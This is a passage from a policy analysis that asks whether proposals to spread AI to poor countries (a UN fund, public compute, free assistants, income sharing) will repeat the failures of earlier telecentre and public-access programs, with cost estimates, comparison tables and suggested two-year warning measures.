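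Under Toyama's amplification thesis, gaps widen because people differ in access, ability and motivation. A trial that gives everyone in the AI group the same tool removes most differences in access, so any remaining gap comes mainly from ability and motivation.

The evidence on ability is mixed. The results for Kenyan business owners fit the thesis closely, and those for pupils in Sierra Leone and Nigeria fit it fairly well. The results for support agents contradict it, because the AI substituted for experience they lacked. The thesis seems to hold when users have to judge and act on the AI's advice, but not when the AI can supply most of the finished work.

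The findings on motivation fit the thesis better. Most pupils in Tennessee made little or no use of the tutor, and in Fischer and colleagues' trial, self-disciplined students got more from the AI tool. But a teacher can provide some of the missing motivation by making the tool part of the lesson, as in Sierra Leone, where 69 percent of pupils in the Gemini classes reached the 12 hours of use the researchers had asked for.

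The studies in which weaker workers gained most also covered a narrow group. A new support agent in Manila is behind her colleagues but ahead of most people her age in the countryside, since she can type, writes good English and has an employer who bought the software. AI can narrow the gap between her and her colleagues while widening the gap between all of them and people without such jobs. A trial that only compares agents with each other can't detect that wider gap.

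A gap can widen without anyone ending up worse off. In Sierra Leone, the pupils who started behind appear to have gained little or nothing, while their classmates gained a lot. In Kenya, however, the weaker owners earned less than they would have without the adviser.

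## What the record predicts for each AI proposal

Someone who expects the AI proposals to go the way of the telecentres is making roughly this argument:

1. Most public access programs failed, in ways that researchers can identify.
2. They failed because companies reached people first, nobody paid the running costs, operators had two conflicting goals, people who were already ahead did most of the using, or lack of access was not what held people back.
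3. A particular AI proposal shares those causes.
4. So that proposal will probably fail in the same way.

### Did most programs fail, and for these reasons?

The claim that most programs failed is too broad. Two thirds of South Africa's telecentres were operating in 2001, and most of the charity's kiosks around Melur stayed open while most of the private ones closed. The claim is better supported for rural centers that were supposed to cover their costs with users' fees. Many of those closed, and others survived by serving people who least needed a subsidy. Much of this record does not apply to an AI proposal that does not depend on fees.

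Researchers also mostly worked out the causes afterward, by asking the people involved. A cause predicts failure only if programs that had it failed more often than programs that didn't, and few researchers could make that comparison. Melur comes closest to allowing one, because the private operators lived on fees while the charity had other income. A lack of money for running costs is therefore the best-supported cause. In Guatemala, the dates leave little doubt that phone companies got there first, and the school trials are good evidence that access alone rarely improves grades. The evidence on operators' conflicting goals is weaker, since it comes mostly from fieldwork in Kerala.

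Sharing a cause also doesn't guarantee failure. American libraries have computers that wear out too, but their towns replace them.

### Proposals the market could overtake

Companies have already brought chatbots to more than a billion people, so a public fund that bought chatbot subscriptions would come too late. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026), a paper on sharing the gains from advanced AI, accepts that markets have spread consumer AI widely, but argues for public investment because many countries lack the infrastructure and institutions to benefit from it.

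Guterres's fund is aimed mostly at those gaps. A company has little reason to train a regulator in Malawi or record speech in a language with 100,000 speakers, so the market is unlikely to overtake that work. It is more likely to overtake the computing the fund provides, because cloud companies already rent chips to anyone who can pay.

The market could overtake some uses of public compute. A student who can't afford chips has no commercial alternative, but a publicly funded language model has to compete with free assistants. The market can't overtake free assistants, because companies already provide them. It won't overtake income sharing either, because companies don't pay dividends to people who own no shares.

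LIRNEasia instead concluded from the World Bank's record that general reforms, such as letting phone companies compete, had succeeded and had sometimes contributed to the failure of projects aimed at poor areas. If AI follows the same course, rules that keep several companies competing on price might do more for poor users than any fund. But phone companies competed to build towers in Guatemala because villagers there would pay for calls, so competition alone won't produce an AI assistant in a language whose speakers have almost nothing to spend.

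### Who pays in the fifth year

Suppose a country uses part of its money from the UN fund to build a small data center with 200 AI chips. The servers cost $7.5 million and last five years, so the country needs to set aside $1.5 million a year to replace them. Running them day and night uses about 1.75 million kilowatt-hours a year, which costs roughly $260,000 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the engineers cost another $200,000 a year. The total is nearly $2 million a year, and the fund may have closed by the fifth year, when the servers need replacing.

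At $2 an hour, renting 200 chips around the clock would cost about $3.5 million a year, so owning them is cheaper only if researchers keep them busy more than about 56 percent of the time. A country that needed them a tenth of the time could rent them for $350,000 a year. These prices are assumptions, but close to what India's data center companies charge before the subsidy. A poor country just starting out should probably rent, and Guterres's plan has such countries rent most of their compute.

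Renting computing power avoids the problem of aging chips but still means paying every month. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* treats AI in government as a continuing operation that needs different funding from a one-time project. Gómez and colleagues gave the same advice about telecentres in 2002, when they proposed funding them like schools.

Companies currently pay for every message to their free assistants, and they can keep doing so as long as investors or paying customers cover the cost. Income sharing is the only proposal that comes with its own operating funds, provided the income exists. Alaska has paid its dividend for more than 40 years because oil companies kept pumping oil.

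### Serving the poor and earning a living

Akshaya's operators were supposed to help the poorest families and also cover their own costs, and they ended up putting their costs first. AI companies that give away assistants face a milder version of this problem. They want new users everywhere, but most of their money comes from businesses and from customers in rich countries, so engineers who have to choose between improving a coding tool and improving answers in Khmer will usually choose the coding tool.

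The AI 10 Billion Initiative's funding conflicts with its goals, because it promises jobs and farming advice but seeks much of its money from private investors. A bank that expects a return will probably prefer a payments company in Nairobi to a voice service for herders. Most of the Indian mission's subsidized chips belong to private data centers, which get paid no matter who rents the chips and so have no particular reason to look for students in small towns. The start-ups that received chips to build Indian-language models will need customers, who are more likely to be banks than laborers.

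A UN fund financed entirely by grants would mostly avoid this conflict, but income sharing might not. A government that holds AI shares for its citizens gains when AI companies earn more, even if they do it by charging those citizens higher prices.

### Who would gain most

The gap in AI use between countries looks much wider when researchers count visits instead of people. According to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, ChatGPT had nearly 50 times as many visits per internet user in high-income countries as in low-income countries in May 2025. Microsoft estimates that the share of people using AI is less than twice as high in the Global North as in the Global South. The two estimates are compatible because the Global South includes many middle-income countries and frequent users add more visits. Web traffic also excludes app use, so the factor of 50 may be too high.

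Kentaro Toyama still holds to amplification, which he calls a law on his website. When a Stanford study predicted that AI could substantially reduce wage inequality, he said he was "personally skeptical" and that the result ultimately came from just a model (Hindi, 2026, *Can artificial intelligence reduce wage inequality?*). His caution is fair, but there is also evidence against him from outside models, since the least skilled support agents gained the most from AI suggestions.

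Public compute almost inevitably goes to people who are already ahead, because using a cluster of chips takes technical training. That would be a failure only if the results never reached anyone else. A capacity fund would also reach officials, universities and engineers first. An equal cash payment to everyone, by contrast, would give a laborer as much as a lawyer and raise the laborer's income by a far larger percentage, though it could still miss people who have no identity papers or bank account. If an international project paid out money in proportion to shareholding, as Intelsat did, rich countries would get most of it.

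### When access is not the main obstacle

In Zambia, an AI system for detecting tuberculosis on chest X-rays failed at first because the internet connection was too slow to send the images to the cloud, so the team switched to a version that ran offline. In Tanzania, similar software worked but cost too much to reach many rural patients. Both cases come from the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Like the telemedicine kiosks, the software depended on other resources, though the problem in Zambia was technical and the team could fix it.

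The International Scientific Panel on AI concluded in November 2026 that access alone does not ensure that a country benefits, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. The panel's brief lists expertise and relevant data as factors, as well as chips. AI applications designed for specific tasks in health and agriculture have already brought documented benefits, according to the brief, which fits the better results of the price kiosks and the Wikipedia room. The World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, went further on computing, saying that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit from AI (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026).

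Capacity funds do well on paper because they would pay for skills and data as well as chips. But a fund under pressure to show results may buy chips first, since a minister can open a data center in a year, while training a generation of engineers takes ten. Income sharing should also do well, because cash would help farmers who could not otherwise afford to act on AI advice.

### How well each cause fits each proposal

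The confidence rating in each cell is a judgment. High confidence means the proposal's design nearly determines the answer or closely related evidence supports it. Low confidence means the answer could easily be wrong.

| Cause of past failures | Capacity funds | Public compute | Free assistants | Income sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market gets there first | Partly (medium) | Partly (medium) | No (high) | No (high) |
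| No money for running costs | Yes (high) | Yes (high) | Not yet (low) | No, once income arrives (medium) |
| Two conflicting goals | Only if investors join (medium) | Partly (low) | Yes (medium) | Partly (low) |
| Used mostly by people already ahead | Yes, at first (medium) | Yes (high) | Yes (medium) | Only if paid by shareholding (high) |
| Access not the main obstacle | Partly (medium) | Yes, in the poorest countries (medium) | Yes, for the rural poor (medium) | No (medium) |
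| **Most likely disappointment** | Money comes late and the work stops when it runs out (medium) | Idle or outdated chips, a few institutions served (medium) | Wide but shallow use (medium) | Payments never start (high) |

Capacity funds and public compute share the most causes of failure with the telecentres. Free assistants share fewer, and those would limit who benefits without closing the service. Income sharing has hardly any of these causes, but that is not a reason for optimism, because its main risk is that nobody pays in, and the telecentre record contains little about that. The short-lived Digital Solidarity Fund is a closer precedent.

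### Phones, speech and falling prices

Three differences between AI assistants and village computers make the comparison weaker, and each has a limit.

Telecentres had to supply a room, computers and an internet connection, while most people who use an AI assistant already have a phone. But according to the World Bank, many more people in developing countries own a mobile phone than a smartphone, and even basic phone ownership remains limited in low-income countries. In Asia and the Pacific, about a quarter of people are still offline, and South Asian women are up to 40 percent less likely than men to own a smartphone, according to UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026). Phones therefore solve the access problem much more often for a shopkeeper's son in a district town than for a widow in the countryside, and the kiosks missed people like her.

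Voice assistants could help the illiterate villagers whom the Melur kiosks mostly missed. The World Bank recommends "small AI", its term for low-cost tools that can work through voice calls, text messages and basic phones. But the panel's brief found that AI performs substantially worse in many underrepresented languages, and that users can get around safety protections more easily in some of them. One participant interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) said AI without Khmer would be "useless" to Cambodians. Poor advice in her own language may leave a farmer worse off than no advice, because she may act on it.

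AI prices have also fallen much faster than computer prices did in the 2000s. The price of using a model about as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT fell from $20 per million tokens (pieces of words) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, according to Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. At that rate, a donor who couldn't afford a service one year might easily afford it two years later.

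Even if AI gets cheaper, the payments recur. A donor who bought a village computer in 2003 paid once for perhaps four years of use, while someone who pays for a year of AI has to pay again to keep it for a second year. People also tend to want the newest model, whose price falls less than the price of last year's.

Suppliers can also withdraw a service, by choice or because a government forces them to. According to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, the US Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on July 1. Washington could not have switched off a village computer this way. A model that a country has downloaded is safer in this respect, but the World Bank's report warns that today's favorable conditions may not last, because the share of notable new models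 that are open has been falling since 2020.

People still lose less when a free AI offer ends than they did when a telecentre closed, because they keep the basic version. After a kiosk closed, the nearest computer might be in another town.

### What $3 billion would buy

The $3 billion fund comes to about $2.50 for each of the roughly 1.2 billion people in the UN's least developed countries, or about 63 cents a year if spent over four years. ChatGPT Go's list price in India was Rs 4,788 a year, or about $55. At that price, the fund would buy a one-year subscription for about 55 million people, fewer than one in 20. It could cover about 14 million people for all four years.

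The cost of supplying the service is a better guide than the list price of subscriptions, which the UN was never going to pay. If each person sends 26 messages a week, the 2025 average for ChatGPT's weekly users, and each message and its answer together use 1,000 tokens, a year's use comes to about 1.35 million tokens per person. On a cheap model costing 50 cents per million tokens, that would cost about 68 cents, so the fund could pay for light use by all 1.2 billion people for more than three and a half years.

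These results, $55 and 68 cents, have different implications for a donor. If poor people need the paid version, the fund is far too small. If a basic assistant is enough, the fund is large enough but mostly unnecessary, because companies already offer that service for free and only about a third of people in these countries are online to use it. Either way, subscriptions look like a poor use of the money.

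The $3 billion is also supposed to help more people than this calculation includes, because the fund would support nearly 90 countries, not only the least developed ones, according to UN India's *From disaster risk to food security, UN presses for people-centred AI*. Divided among that many countries, the fund can pay for a few hundred trained people and some good data in each, and would depend on governments to fund the rest.

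### The UN fund and Guatemala's phones

| | Guatemala's rural ICT subsidy | Global Fund for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | World Bank board approved the loan in 2006 | UN member states asked for financing options in September 2024 |
| Money at that point | $15.7 million | None |
| Time that passed | 30 months before the agencies had a funded unit to do the work | 26 months by December 2026, with no fund |
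| What the market did | Mobile subscriptions rose from 8 million to 18 million by late 2009 | AI use in the Global South rose from 13.1 to 16.2 percent of working-age people between early 2025 and mid-2026 |

Guatemala's 30 months began after the board had approved the money, a stage the UN fund has not reached. Getting from a request by member states, through Guterres's report on voluntary financing options, to a target without donors has taken 26 months. If governments set up the fund in mid-2027 and then took as long as Guatemala did, the first projects would start around the end of 2029. Procurement could slow even an efficient fund. The World Bank's evaluators found that it took an average of 27 months on the bank's ICT projects, and chips that took that long could be a generation old when they arrived.

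The politics have not become easier either. Guterres, the fund's main sponsor, is stepping down after ten years (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026). On November 25, 2026, a UN committee approved a draft resolution on the UN's role in AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected (EconoTimes, 2026). The vote was about governance and decided nothing about the fund, but European governments are among the likeliest donors, and the next secretary-general will need them.

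The delay would probably do less damage than it did in Guatemala. Mobile subscriptions there grew by 26 to 31 percent a year, while AI use in the Global South has been growing by about 21 percent a year. If that continued until the end of 2029, about 31 percent of working-age people in the Global South would use AI, and the share would be lower in the poorest countries. Most of the people the fund is meant to help would still be without AI, and the market would still have done little about training and data. So the fund might arrive in time to be useful, but a country that waited for it before training anyone would lose three years.

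### Lessons other writers have drawn

Most writers who compare AI with earlier access programs choose One Laptop per Child, not telecentres. UNDP tells Asian governments not to "repeat" what it sees as that program's mistake, delivering machines without trained teachers, local content or reliable connections. Similar spending on AI could run into a skills gap that UNDP cites. About one in four city dwellers in the region can do a basic spreadsheet calculation, compared with fewer than one in five people in the countryside. UNDP advises governments to put training first, share computing and models with neighboring countries, and start the poorest places with tools that work offline or on basic phones.

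Vota (2025), in *OLPC's Predictable Failure*, uses the ten-year results from Peru to make a similar point about teachers, and complains that education technology funders keep refusing to learn it. Brookings' *Will AI in education succeed* (2026) argues that earlier classroom tools succeeded or failed because of the conditions around them, and that AI programs are now testing those conditions again. The World Bank's *Two visions for EdTech* describes Hole in the Wall, a program much closer to a telecentre, which put one computer in a community for children to share instead of giving each child a laptop. These writers mostly agree, but they draw on overlapping evidence from schools, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

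*Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2020), a survey of research projects, draws on the field that studied the telecentres. The main lesson it takes from that field is that people matter more to a project's impact than the technology does, and that researchers have to find an intervention the people involved will accept. It also notes that many AI projects improve work that would happen anyway. Without AI, wildlife rangers would still patrol and the city of Flint would still replace its contaminated water pipes. Similarly, most of the access programs that lasted added computers to something that already had staff and a budget.

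Mobile phones have a more encouraging record. During the pandemic, teachers in Botswana gave lessons over phone calls, matching each lesson to what the pupil could already do, and a randomized trial found impressive gains. A writer at the Center for Global Development, a think tank, concludes that donors should use AI to extend programs that trials have already shown to work instead of applying it to everything. That is sensible advice for a fund with $2.50 per person, but it would leave out problems that nobody has run trials on yet.

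Most supporters of an AI fund have global health programs in mind as the model. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would buy or develop AI systems and distribute them to people the market serves badly, and cited the vaccine alliance Gavi as a precedent. Friends of Europe, a think tank, suggests the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria as a possible model for other global public goods. By 2022 that fund had invested $53 billion and helped save 50 million lives.

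The health funds show that donors can pay for something year after year. But the health fund spent $53 billion over about 20 years, or about $2.65 billion a year, so the AI fund's entire target is little more than one year of that spending. The Center for Global Development considered budget cuts unavoidable even at the health fund, because several donors had not yet made pledges and the $4.6 billion the United States had promised depended on yearly votes in Congress and on other donors' contributions.

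The comparison with medicine is also limited. A vaccine works about as well in Lagos as in London, and a clinic can record whether a child received it. AI is more like HIV treatment, because the benefit stops when the payments stop, but nobody yet knows how much AI to provide. A smaller health project may be a better guide to what a modest fund could do. The Clinton Health Access Initiative (2026) describes the AI Commons for Global Health, whose four working groups are preparing shared materials, including a marketplace for health data and a free design for tools that support clinicians' decisions. A design costs little to copy and doesn't wear out like a chip, though somebody will have to keep it up to date.

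### What to measure within two years

The usual numbers are easy to collect but are poor evidence of whether a scheme is working. The UN panel's brief warns that counts of computing power, models and trained people give only a partial picture. Counting rooms opened would also have made a telecentre program look healthy for two years.

| Measure | Warning sign after two years | What it would suggest |
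|---|---|---|
| Money spent, as a share of money promised | Less than a third | The funds are piling up, as in South Africa and Brazil |
| Running costs for years three to five in somebody's signed budget | No budget | The service will stop with the grant |
| Use in areas with the program and similar areas without it | No difference | The market would have done it anyway |
| The poorest fifth's share of users, divided by its share of the population | Below 0.5 | People already ahead are getting most of the benefit |
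| Chip-hours used, as a share of hours offered | Below half | The scheme bought more capacity than researchers needed |
| Share of chip-hours going to the five largest users | Above 80 percent | A few institutions are getting nearly everything |
| People still using the tool three months after training or a free offer ends | Fewer than a third | They tried it and did not find it useful, or can't afford it |

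The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and a large chip award to one good team could justifiably break the 80 percent rule. Setting thresholds before a scheme starts matters more than their exact values, because a bad number is easy to explain away afterward.

Measuring this doesn't need an expensive study. Suppose a phone survey reaches 1,000 adults in a district, including 200 from the poorest fifth, and finds that 16 percent of all adults use the service but only 6 percent of the poorest do, a ratio of 0.38. With 200 people, the 6 percent could be off by about 3 points either way, so the gap is too large to be sampling error. People without phones would have to be interviewed in person, because leaving them out would exclude many of the poorest and make the scheme look fairer than it is.

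Measuring benefit takes more planning. A government that can't start everywhere at once could draw lots to decide which districts go first and compare them with those still waiting. Two years is long enough to see a change in test scores or clinicians' mistakes, but probably not in incomes. The trials in Sierra Leone and Nairobi found such changes in scores and mistakes in much less time. Few projects measure benefit. According to the World Bank, only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

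OpenAI could run one test without a new scheme. As the first free years of ChatGPT Go in India end, it can see how many users start paying, how many go back to the basic version and how many stop using ChatGPT, and it could publish the figures by state.
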